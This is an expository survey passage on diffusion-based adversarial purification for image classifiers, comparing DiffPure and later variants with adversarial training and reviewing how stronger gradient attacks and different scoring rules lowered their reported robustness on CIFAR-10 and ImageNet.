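Nie and colleagues claimed that DiffPure achieved 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 89.02% clean accuracy. They ran AutoAttack on 512 test images and averaged gradients over 20 random runs. On the same images, the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data reached 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.93% with a standard ResNet-50 classifier, compared with 37.89% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. Against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure only matched adversarial training, at 78.58% compared with 78.32%.

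Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second stochastic differential equation instead of storing every intermediate image, so it needs only a fixed amount of memory. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors in solving the equations are small. Stronger attacks have since reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to about 46%.

The case for purification in 2022 rested largely on attacks that adversarial training had not anticipated. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with published results for networks trained against a single kind of attack. They used one value of t*, 0.125, for all three tests:

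| Defence on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training against distortion | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification", which introduced DiffPure, also compared diffusion models with GANs as purifiers, using photographs of faces and a classifier that detects eyeglasses. Under BPDA with EOT at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the classifier kept 10.80% accuracy when a modern GAN searched for the latent code, 75.00% when the same kind of GAN used a trained encoder to predict the code, and 90.63% with DiffPure. DiffPure's figure is probably too high, because on CIFAR-10 this type of attack left it with 81.40%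 accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced it to 70.64%.

Nie and colleagues ran the black-box Square Attack separately to check for gradient masking. DiffPure kept 85.42% accuracy, more than under AutoAttack, and they took this as evidence that masking did not explain its robustness. The check is weak for a randomised defence because Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, and the defence's randomness makes these loss comparisons unreliable.

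Nie and colleagues acknowledged that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use. Purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1 took 10.56 seconds on a V100 graphics card, 190 times as long as classification alone, and the time grows in proportion to t*. They also acknowledged that DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that alter an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

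### Does purification recover the original image?

The usual explanation is that purification projects an attacked image back onto the set of natural images. For a perfect diffusion model this has a precise form. Given a noised image x_t, the reverse process draws a clean image x from the conditional density

p(x | x_t) ∝ p(x) · exp( −‖x_t − √α_t · x‖² / (2(1 − α_t)) ).

The first factor, p(x), is larger for images more typical of the training data, and the second is larger for images that could easily have produced x_t. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds on this conditional density to prove robustness by purifying an image several times and taking a vote.

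In the worked example, when x_t comes from an image attacked with the full budget, the second factor typically favours the attacked image over the clean one by more than 10²² to 1. The denoiser will favour the clean image only if p(x) favours it by even more. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a ratio of 1.017 for each of 3,072 pixel values multiplies to about the same number. The projection argument depends on the diffusion model having learned these small differences correctly, including for images that an attacker has chosen to exploit its errors.

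Even a perfect model would not return the original image exactly, because the reverse process samples at random from the natural images that fit x_t, and the original is only one of them. Purification should therefore also change an unattacked image somewhat.

Liu and Wei measured how much purification changes an image. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with PGD, using exact gradients through a diffusion model that ran 100 steps forwards and 100 back. The average ℓ2 distance from the clean image was 1.08 before purification and 3.65 afterwards. Purified images were also less similar to the originals under SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. Random noise of the same ℓ∞ size gave almost the same result, with the distance rising from 1.00 to 3.60. Purification clearly reduced the distance only for much larger disturbances, for example from 8.03 to 5.26.

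As a population, however, the purified images resembled clean images more closely than the attacked ones did. Liu and Wei found that purification lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' first theorem. But closer populations do not imply greater robustness. Of the three versions of the reverse process that Liu and Wei compared, a deterministic one reduced the distance most but was the least robust.

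These results rule out the simple account that purification shrinks the attacker's change, but they are compatible with a weaker version of the projection argument. A purified picture of a dog can differ from the original in thousands of pixel values and still be a natural picture of one, which is all the classifier needs. But this version does not explain why an attacker couldn't steer the purifier towards a natural image of something else.

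### Protection through randomness

An attacker may fail to steer the purifier because the purifier's random draws affect the output far more than the attack does. Liu and Wei purified 50 images under every combination of 50 small perturbations and 50 sets of random draws. When they fixed the input and varied the draws, the outputs were on average 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the draws and varied the perturbation, the outputs were on average only 0.24 from their centre, although the perturbed inputs were 1.00 from theirs. The draws accounted for about 170 times as much variance as the perturbations.

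An attacker computes gradients with one set of random draws, and the defender then classifies the image with another. Liu and Wei fixed the random seeds so that the attack and the test used the same draws. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 fell from 71.9% with fresh draws to 23.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. When they computed the attack with one fixed set of draws and tested it with another, robust accuracy was 77.4%, so the attack transfers poorly to the same purifier with different random numbers.

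On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the draws reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. That test covered 200 images and used only BPDA, because exact gradients were too computationally demanding, so a better attack might reduce accuracy further.

An earlier result from Nie and colleagues supports this. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one that produces the same distribution of images, DiffPure's robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. But adding more randomness did not reliably help. Choosing t* at random from a narrow range around 0.1 raised robust accuracy to 72.14%, while a wider range lowered it to 69.21%.

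The 23.7% figure estimates the accuracy DiffPure retains once unpredictability no longer protects it. Fixing the draws gives the attacker more knowledge than the usual white-box setting allows, so the figure does not estimate DiffPure's accuracy in that setting.

Liu and Wei also argue that EOT is a suboptimal attack, because its gradients had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of an attack on the specific random draws used in the test. But an attacker who cannot foresee the draws can do no better than target the defence's average behaviour, so the low correlation does not show that EOT has failed. EOT's strength depends on whether the attacker averages over enough runs and takes enough steps. With 15 runs per step and 40 steps, Liu and Wei measured 59.3% accuracy, well above the roughly 46% found with stronger attacks of the same kind.

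Unpredictability can raise a classifier's measured accuracy by protecting it from attack. Noisy gradients also raise measured accuracy, but only by making the evaluation misleading. The two effects are hard to separate without an attack that uses a great deal of compute. Unpredictability protects less if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error.

### Compression of small changes

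An undefended classifier keeps essentially no accuracy under the same attack, so the 23.7% that remains with fixed draws needs another explanation. Liu and Wei propose that the purifier compresses the region around each image. They define the compression rate as the distance between two purified images divided by the distance between the inputs, with the same draws for both. For random perturbations the rate was 0.231, so the distance shrank by more than three quarters.

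The rate varied with the number of steps and the type of purifier. Liu and Wei also tested a version that skips the noising stage and passes the image directly to the reverse process. The table gives compression rates for random perturbations, and robust accuracy under PGD with fixed draws.

| Diffusion steps | DiffPure: compression rate | DiffPure: robust accuracy | Reverse only: compression rate | Reverse only: robust accuracy |
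|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| 200 | 0.187 | 39.5% | 0.174 | 46.5% |
| 300 | 0.185 | 40.2% | 0.200 | 42.6% |

Stronger compression was associated with higher robustness in both versions and in the deterministic one, which had a rate of 0.281 and 10.9% accuracy. The reverse-only version did better than DiffPure at every length in the table, which suggests the denoiser contributes more to the defence than the added noise does. Clean accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, so the longest processes are not necessarily the best defences. Liu and Wei warn that gradients may become unreliable over so many steps, which would inflate the figures in the last row.

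Compression explains robustness less well than the table suggests, because attacks do not perturb images in random directions. Along the directions that PGD found, DiffPure's compression rate was 0.80 for images on which the attack failed and 0.99 for images on which it succeeded, so in the second group the change reached the classifier at almost its full size. Over 90% of the singular values of the purifier's derivative are below 0.25, which means it strongly compresses most directions. But 1.3% are above 1, and an attacker needs only a few of these directions, in which the purifier amplifies changes. The compression rate for random perturbations may predict robustness because it indicates how many such directions remain.

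### Guidance towards the input

Most later variants try to improve the trade-off in t*. One approach uses the input to guide the reverse process, so that the defence can add more noise without losing the content of the picture. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (GDMP), by Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), does this by pulling the partly cleaned image towards the input at each reverse step.

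Nguyen and colleagues observe that when the input is an attacked image, GDMP can bring the purified image so close to it that the attacker's changes are restored. They also note that GDMP's evaluation hid the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker, so it was not a realistic white-box test. GDMP did poorly when other researchers attacked it using full gradients.

MimicDiffusion starts the reverse process from pure noise and uses the input image only for guidance. The attacker's changes are therefore absent at the start, but they can enter at every later step because the defence has no other information about what the picture should show. An attack that ignores the guidance, or approximates its gradient badly, would miss the only route by which the input affects the output.

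### Noise set for each image

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, keep the basic method but choose t*, the number of noise steps, separately for each image. In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a purified image of a dog as a frog after 100 steps of noise but labelled it correctly after 60. Other images needed more than 100 steps to remove the attack.

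Sun and colleagues' method, SSNI, uses the length of an image's score vector to estimate how much noise the image needs. Clean images tend to lie where the probability density is high and the score is small. On a batch of CIFAR-10 images, they found that the score vector grew longer as the attack budget increased from 0 to 8/255. SSNI calculates this length with a pretrained network and converts it into a noise level, so cleaner images receive less noise.

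Sun and colleagues combined SSNI with DiffPure and two other purifiers, and reported higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both on clean images and under an adaptive white-box attack. But SSNI also lets an attacker look for a change that both misleads the classifier and keeps the score small, so that the defence adds too little noise. A convincing test of SSNI therefore has to use an attack that accounts for how the defence chooses the noise level.

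### Amplified noise

NADD, by Nguyen and colleagues, adds far more noise than DiffPure. Its diffusion model adds noise without scaling down the image, with a standard deviation of up to 16 in the preferred CIFAR-10 setting. In the same units, DiffPure's noise at t* = 0.1 is about 0.34. At a level of 16, the noise hides the attack, because even a full-budget change shifts the image by only about 0.2 standard deviations of the noise.

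So much noise also hides the photograph, and NADD uses the input to recover it. The defence first picks a target by moving the input a short random distance in a random direction. Each reverse step then combines two movements:

step = (1 − w) · (the diffusion model's step) + w · (a step towards the target).

The weight w starts high and decreases as the noise falls. Nguyen and colleagues call this a ring proximity correction, because the possible targets form a ring around the input, close enough to preserve its content but not identical to it. They also add fresh noise during the reverse process.

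The target still contains nearly all of the attacker's change, since a short random shift spread over 3,072 values hides very little of it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy was close to zero when the correction continued to the end, because the process rebuilt the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, they therefore stop the correction once the noise level falls to about 0.585, and the diffusion model finishes the cleaning alone. Much of NADD's protection must come from this last stage, which begins at a noise level less than twice DiffPure's.

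NADD needs fewer than 38 reverse steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. Nguyen and colleagues attacked it on 512 images, averaging over 20 runs. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 85.24% under BPDA with EOT, 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under 200 steps of PGD with EOT. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture had 66.01% accuracy under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. NADD was more accurate under AutoAttack, but less accurate when each defence is judged by the attack that lowers its accuracy most.

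This also affects the claim of a new record on ImageNet, where NADD kept 44.23% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. Both figures come from AutoAttack, which overestimated NADD's robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points relative to PGD. The speedup is easier to accept. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, against 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for an earlier purifier that runs its diffusion model eight times. Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work attacks designed specifically against the ring correction and the amplified noise.

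## How robust is diffusion purification under a strong attack?

DiffPure is much less robust than Nie and colleagues reported in 2022. They measured 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The strongest attacks since then have reduced accuracy to between 10% and 48%. Better gradients explain the drop from about 70% to the mid-forties. Most of the remaining range comes from differences in scoring. DiffPure can label the same image differently on each run, and researchers disagree about when an attack on such a defence has succeeded.

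### Why DiffPure is hard to attack

An attacker who wants exact gradients has to differentiate through the whole purification process. DiffPure runs its denoising network, which has tens of layers, 100 times for each CIFAR-10 image, so the gradient must pass through thousands of layers. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) name three problems with this gradient: it can vanish or explode, it takes too much memory to compute, and it changes from run to run.

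Memory was the main obstacle for early evaluators. Ordinary backpropagation stores every layer's intermediate values until it finishes, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

Randomness multiplies the computation an attack needs. With 100 attack steps and 20 purification runs per step, EOT calls the denoising network 200,000 times per image before it computes any derivatives. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image for such an attack, and one experiment on 510 images took nine days. Because these attacks take so long, most researchers test purifiers on no more than a few hundred images.

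### Three ways to compute the gradient

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, whose gradients are only as accurate as its numerical solver. Lee and Kim tested the method on SODEF, a defence that has no diffusion model and is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. AutoAttack left SODEF with 57.76% accuracy using adjoint gradients and 49.28% using exact ones. The same classifier without SODEF kept 53.69%, so the adjoint gradients made SODEF look helpful when it actually reduced robustness.

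Lee and Kim proposed attacking diffusion purifiers through a surrogate chain, which removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. The attacker computes gradients through this shorter chain, for instance with ten steps instead of 100, and then tests the altered image on the full defence. The gradients are approximate, but they come from a process very similar to the real one. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used the surrogate.

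Checkpointing gives exact gradients by trading time for memory:

1. Run the purifier and save only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Take the last step and recompute it from the saved image and noise.
3. Differentiate that single step, multiply the result by the gradient carried back so far, and discard the intermediate values.
4. Repeat for the step before it, until the gradient reaches the input.

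Each pass through the loop applies the chain rule once:

∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t.

Memory use hardly depends on the number of steps, and in a test by Du and colleagues the computation took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation. Kang and colleagues were the first to use this approach against diffusion purifiers, but only for models with discrete steps. Against DiffPure they kept the adjoint method and added a second term to the loss:

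L = L_class + λ · E_t[ α(t) · d(x_t, x′_t) ].

Here x_t is the image at time t while DiffPure adds noise, x′_t is the image at the same time while it removes noise, and d is the distance between them. L_class is the usual classification loss, and α(t) and λ are weights. Increasing the extra term pushes x′_t away from x_t at many time steps, so part of the attacker's gradient passes through fewer steps to reach the input. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 46.88%.

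Du and colleagues later compared the gradient methods using the same scoring procedure. When each attacked image was purified once, the adjoint attack barely worked, leaving 88.33% accuracy on 100 images, while the surrogate left 50.39% and exact gradients left 43.53%, both on 510 images.

### Errors in the attack code

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier checkpointing code and concluded that supposedly exact gradients were often wrong. Their paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, lists several faults:

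- **Too few runs.** Earlier attacks averaged 10 to 20 runs at each step, but the gradient keeps getting steadier up to about 64.
- **Rounding of time.** A widely used solver stores time in a different number format from the checkpointing code, so the two call the denoising network at slightly different times. At DiffPure's usual setting, the error was as large as the gradient itself.
- **Unrepeated randomness.** Some code didn't reproduce the original noise when it recomputed a step. This hardly matters for DiffPure but can corrupt gradients for purifiers whose guidance is itself random. Small differences between graphics-card routines had a negligible effect.
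- **Missing guidance gradients.** In a guided purifier, the input also affects every reverse step directly. Earlier attacks ignored this path. For the guided purifier GDMP, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the true gradient.
- **Mismatched steps.** The code for DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, ran the purifier forwards in small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger.

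The error sizes come from tests on a single CIFAR-10 image, so they show that the faults can be severe but not how severe they usually are. The effect is clearer across a whole test, where Yiming Liu and colleagues had reported 62.11% accuracy for DiffPure under a checkpointed attack. Kassis and colleagues reduced this to 48.05% with their corrected code and only ten attack steps.

However, their corrected code did not beat the surrogate in that test. Kassis and colleagues claim a lead of 0.23 points over Lee and Kim, whose result they give as 48.28%, but that figure is the sum of Lee and Kim's reported mean (46.84%) and standard deviation (1.44 points). Exact gradients did beat the surrogate in a separate test with majority voting, leaving 39.45% accuracy compared with 43.75%.

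### The CIFAR-10 results side by side

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) changed both the attack and the scoring. They argued that testing one purification per image understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit an image, so they purified each image several times and counted the attack as successful if any of those attempts produced an error.

The table lists the main results for DiffPure at 8/255. WRN-28 and WRN-70 are smaller and larger versions of the WideResNet classifier. Under "worst of 10", an input fails if the classifier gets it wrong after any of ten purifications. Under "majority of 10", it fails only if the majority label is wrong. "Average of 50" uses the classifier's mean scores over 50 purifications.

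| Tested by | Classifier | Images | Attack and gradients | Scoring | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28 | 512 | AutoAttack, adjoint | one run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28 | 512 | PGD, surrogate | one run | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | WRN-28 | probably 64 | DiffAttack, adjoint | one run | 46.88% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70 | probably 512 | DiffHammer, mismatched steps | worst of 10 | 22.66% |
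| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28 | 256 | AutoAttack, exact | one run | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70 | 256 | AutoAttack, exact | worst of 10 | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70 | 256 | AutoAttack, exact | majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70 | 256 | DiffHammer, exact | worst of 10 | 10.16% |
| Du and colleagues | WRN-28 | 510 | AutoAttack's version of PGD, exact | one run | 45.69% |
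| Du and colleagues | WRN-28 | 510 | AutoAttack's version of PGD, exact | average of 50 | 42.75% |

The two uncertain image counts are inferred from the reported accuracies. Allowing for rounding, the accuracies that Kang and colleagues measured for DiffPure are all multiples of 1/64, and the DiffHammer results that Kassis and colleagues quote are all multiples of 1/512.

Small test sets make these figures imprecise. If a defence has true accuracy p, the standard error on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 39.45% on 256 images, this is 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 45%. For 42.75% on 510 images, it is 2.2 points. The majority result of Kassis and colleagues and the average result of Du and colleagues are therefore statistically compatible. With only 64 images, the 95% margin is about ±12 points.

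Since 2023, four research groups have obtained one-run results between 45% and 48%, despite using different gradient methods. The much lower figures all come from worst-of-10 scoring.

### One error or a majority of errors

Suppose one purification of an attacked image leads to an error with probability 0.1, independently each time. An attacker who submits the image ten times gets at least one error with probability

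1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If the defender instead purifies the image 11 times and takes the majority label, the defence fails only when at least six runs give the wrong label, which happens about 0.03% of the time. An attack that probably succeeds under the first rule therefore almost certainly fails under majority voting.

| Chance of an error in one run | At least one error in 10 runs | At least 6 errors in 11 runs |
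|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 25% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 75% |

Voting over repeated purifications raises accuracy on images that are usually classified correctly and lowers it on images that are usually misclassified. Du and colleagues observed both effects with DiffPure. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, averaging over 50 purifications instead of using one raised accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%. Under the stronger ℓ∞ attack, it lowered accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76%.

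Worst-of-10 scoring can make even a poor attack look strong. Kassis and colleagues also tested BPDA, which ignores the purifier when it computes gradients. Against BPDA, DiffPure kept 72.27% accuracy by majority vote but 32.81% by worst-of-10 scoring, a difference of nearly 40 points.

### When the attack stops

The attacker gets more chances than the label "worst of 10" suggests. Kassis and colleagues purify the current image ten times at every step of the attack and stop as soon as one purification leads to an error. An attack of 100 steps can therefore include 1,000 purifications. If each had a 1% chance of an error, at least one error would be almost certain, but a new purification of the resulting image would still lead to a correct classification 99% of the time.

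Du and colleagues object to this kind of scoring. They finish the attack, save the altered image and purify it again with new random draws. Against DiffAttack, they measured DiffPure's accuracy at 55.49% with one new purification and 61.57% with the average of 50, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues reported. They also attacked the same 60 images three times. With one purification, the accuracies were 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Averaging 50 purifications reduced the standard deviation to 1.7 points.

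Another test by Kassis and colleagues suggests that the stopping rule matters. They attacked DiffPure for 20 steps, then purified only the final image 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any purified copy was misclassified. Even with 20 chances for an error, the larger classifier kept 35.16% accuracy, about twice its worst-of-10 score of 17.19%. The shorter attack may explain part of the difference, although in an example from Du and colleagues the attack's loss levelled off after about 20 steps.

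Stray errors don't fully explain the low worst-case score, which stayed at about 17% when Kassis and colleagues raised the number of purifications at each step from 10 to 128. Roughly a sixth of the images evidently resist the attack on nearly every run. But the test has no matching baseline for unattacked images, some of which would also fail at least once in 1,000 tries. The clean accuracy reported beside these scores, 89.06%, comes from a single purification.

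Early stopping probably affects the majority score too. If an image is misclassified after 40% of purifications, six or more of ten will be wrong about 17% of the time, and the attack can check again at every step. With 128 purifications, the chance of a wrong majority falls below 1%. DiffPure's majority score rose from 39.45% with ten purifications to 47.72% with 128. Kassis and colleagues attribute the increase to the benefits of voting, but fewer accidental majorities may account for part of it.

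The stopping rule may also explain why AutoAttack did less damage than plain PGD in Lee and Kim's tests. With the same surrogate gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD, so they recommended PGD for testing purifiers. Standard AutoAttack stops working on an image once it is misclassified, but purifying that image again may give the right label. Du and colleagues instead kept the image with the highest loss and found almost no difference between PGD and AutoAttack's version of PGD.

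### Which score fits which system

The right score depends on how the system handles repeated submissions. Wang and colleagues considered login systems, where an attacker might get about ten attempts before being locked out. Kassis and colleagues point out that filters for spam, phishing and child abuse images often keep no record of earlier attempts, so attackers can resubmit as often as they like. If such a filter classifies a single purification each time, any image with even a small chance of being misclassified will eventually get through.

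The figures of 35.16% for the larger classifier and 30.86% for the smaller one are the closest match for an attacker who prepares an image in advance and then submits it up to 20 times. The 17.19% figure better matches an attacker who can submit every intermediate version to the live system and see the result. If the system processes an image only once, as a camera might with a passing object, the one-run figures of about 45% to 48% are more relevant.

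A defender can remove most of the benefit of resubmission by voting over several purified copies of an image, and the majority and average scores then apply. Voting takes less extra time than the number of copies suggests, because a graphics card can purify several in parallel. On an A100 card, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.29 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 image, 6.54 seconds for ten copies and 26.53 seconds for 128.

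DiffPure is not competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by any of these scores. The adversarially trained network that beat NADD under PGD, also a WRN-28, kept 66.01% accuracy. That network is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same image.

### What the DiffBreak theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the defence's weakness. They claim that an attack with accurate gradients effectively targets the denoising network instead of the classifier, and makes it generate adversarial images. Their proof begins with the average chance of an error for an input x:

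Q(x) = ∫ P(error | x̂) · p(x̂ | x) dx̂,

where x̂ is a purified image and p(x̂ | x) is the probability density of obtaining it from x. In this formula only p depends on x, so the attacker can raise Q only by changing which purified images the defence produces. The proof then rewrites Q as an average over the purifier's random draws and moves the derivative inside, which gives the same average gradient that EOT estimates. The result therefore justifies a standard attack with exact gradients, and it requires no special loss for diffusion models.

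The theorem does not establish that such an attack will succeed, because the attacker may get stuck in a poor local maximum and the theorem includes neither the perturbation budget nor a lower bound on the error rate. The derivation also works for other smooth random preprocessing, including added Gaussian noise, so it does not reveal a weakness specific to diffusion models. The attack changes only the input and leaves the denoising network's weights fixed, although Kassis and colleagues describe it as changing the network's parameters. The attack does not bypass the classifier either, because the classifier's gradient enters the calculation through the chain rule.

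The theorem still supports the main objection to the projection argument, which is that an attacker can search for inputs on which the denoising network is inaccurate. Only experiments can show how often this search succeeds.

### Do diffusion models need special attacks?

Wang and colleagues designed DiffHammer because they believed EOT faces a "gradient dilemma", in which different random runs can require different changes to the image, so the average change may be a poor direction for all of them. DiffHammer concentrates on the runs that look vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reject this fixed division of runs because the attack itself can change which runs are vulnerable. To test the specialised attacks fairly, they used the same method to compute exact gradients for the plain attack, DiffAttack and DiffHammer.

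DiffAttack and DiffHammer have no reliable advantage over the plain attack when the attacker has to change the label chosen by majority vote. Against DiffPure, the plain attack and DiffAttack both left 39.45% accuracy, and DiffHammer left 38.28%, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly weaker than the plain attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8%. DiffAttack was slightly stronger than the plain attack against GDMP but more than nine points weaker on an ImageNet classifier.

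The worst-of-10 results are less clear. DiffHammer left DiffPure with 10.16% accuracy, while the plain attack left it with 17.19%. That gap is 18 of 256 images, more than twice its standard error, although Kassis and colleagues dismiss differences in this range as random variation. An attack that concentrates on vulnerable runs may well be better at causing a single error. But DiffHammer had no such advantage on GDMP, where it left 7.81% accuracy and the plain attack left 7.03%.

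### Guided purifiers and other variants

Guidance towards the input makes purification less robust under these attacks. When Lee and Kim attacked GDMP on CIFAR-10 using surrogate gradients, it kept 38.44% accuracy without guidance. Guidance based on squared pixel differences reduced this to 24.06%, and guidance based on visual similarity (SSIM) reduced it to 6.88%. The problem had not shown up under BPDA, where all three versions kept about 75%.

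MimicDiffusion, which uses the input only for guidance, lost even more of its reported robustness. Its designers claimed 92.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28. The guidance at each step is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate through it, and standard software doesn't keep the information needed for this by default. The original attack therefore had no useful gradient. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient path and evaluated the defence with 128 purifications, its majority score fell to 25.78% and its worst-case score to 2.73%. The majority score is below DiffPure's 47.72%, although that figure is for the larger classifier.

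Exact gradients had a similar effect on an older type of purifier, which cleans an image with 1,500 small random steps guided by an energy-based model. This model assigns low energy to natural-looking images. Earlier researchers had reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a smoother version of the model so that its second derivatives would be useful. With this version, accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% when the attack used exact gradients.

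Lee and Kim tried to strengthen purification by cleaning each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and combining ten complete runs. Against an attack using surrogate gradients, their purifier kept 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nine points more than DiffPure but ten fewer than the adversarially trained network. Exact gradients might lower this further, because the attack had to approximate the gradients through a very long chain of purification steps.

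Placing a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier didn't help either. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from the combination under attacks that used adjoint gradients. In Lee and Kim's tests, one such classifier kept 69.03% accuracy alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 steps of noise, and 52.97% with 200 steps. The purifier apparently removed details the classifier relied on, or moved images to regions where adversarial training no longer protected the classifier.

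### Results on ImageNet

The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for three common classifiers. The first two are convolutional networks, and DeiT-S is a transformer.

| Tested by | Scoring | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | one run | 40.93% | 44.39% | 43.18% |
| Lee and Kim | one run | 38.71% | – | – |
| Kang and colleagues | one run | 28.13% | 31.25% | 32.81% |
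| Kassis and colleagues | majority of 8 | – | 29.69% | 32.81% |
| Kassis and colleagues | worst of 8 | – | 12.11% | 21.09% |
| Du and colleagues | average of 50 | 22% | 34% | – |

Lee and Kim's attack used only 20 steps on ImageNet, against 200 on CIFAR-10, which may explain why it was less effective there. Du and colleagues used 50 steps and exact gradients but tested only 100 images, so their 22% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Even the top of that range is below the 39.11% that Lee and Kim list for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Diffusion purification has therefore lost the small lead that Nie and colleagues claimed for it on ImageNet.

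### Smooth changes instead of pixel noise

Majority voting left DiffPure with a fair amount of robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, so Kassis and colleagues looked for changes that would survive purification more consistently. Ordinary attacks alter each pixel with little regard for its neighbours, and the noise DiffPure adds can easily mask such fine-grained changes. Their low-frequency attack spreads changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. It passes the image through a series of smoothing filters F, with separate weights for every pixel, and learns these weights together with a direct change δ:

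minimise ℓ(F(x + δ)) + c · max( LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 ).

The first term falls as the classifier's answer gets worse. LPIPS compares two images using the internal features of a neural network and is meant to approximate human judgements of similarity. The large constant c penalises any image whose LPIPS distance exceeds the limit of 0.05, and the attack discards results that remain above it.

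On CIFAR-10, with a majority vote over 128 purifications, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% on WRN-28 and 3.13% on WRN-70, and GDMP's to at most 0.39%. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight purifications, no combination of purifier and classifier exceeded 0.39% accuracy.

These results are for a different threat model from the 8/255 tests. A smooth change can alter pixel values by much more than 8 levels while staying within the LPIPS limit. Kassis and colleagues took the limit from earlier work and showed example images, but did not ask people whether they noticed the changes. An LPIPS score depends on a neural network, so an attack might also exploit that network's errors.

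The attack reduced the accuracy of even an adversarially trained WRN-28 to 0.78%, apparently with DiffPure in front of it. Adversarial training against small pixel changes evidently gives no protection here. Kassis and colleagues report no result for such a network without purification, so their experiments leave open whether purification makes a classifier more or less vulnerable to smooth changes.

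They also re-tested spatial distortion, which shifts pixels instead of changing their values. DiffPure's 55.0% accuracy against this attack had been part of the original argument that purification could defend against unforeseen threats. With corrected gradients, spatial distortion defeated the purifiers on both datasets, even under majority voting. The changes were hard to see in small CIFAR-10 images but visibly damaged ImageNet images, so the attack has little practical use on ImageNet.

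## Can a diffusion model be the classifier?

A diffusion model that accepts a class label can classify images without a separate classifier. The method compares how accurately the network predicts the noise in an image under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. The best-known version, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), reportedly keeps 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, far more than DiffPure. No independent attack on the complete RDC appears to have been published, and a re-test of one of its two stages casts doubt on the figure.

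### From denoising error to class probability

Ordinary image classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x, directly. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), the probability density of the image within class y, and derives the label from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / Σ_k p(x | k) · p(k).

If all classes are equally common, the p(y) terms cancel, and the best label is the one with the largest p(x | y).

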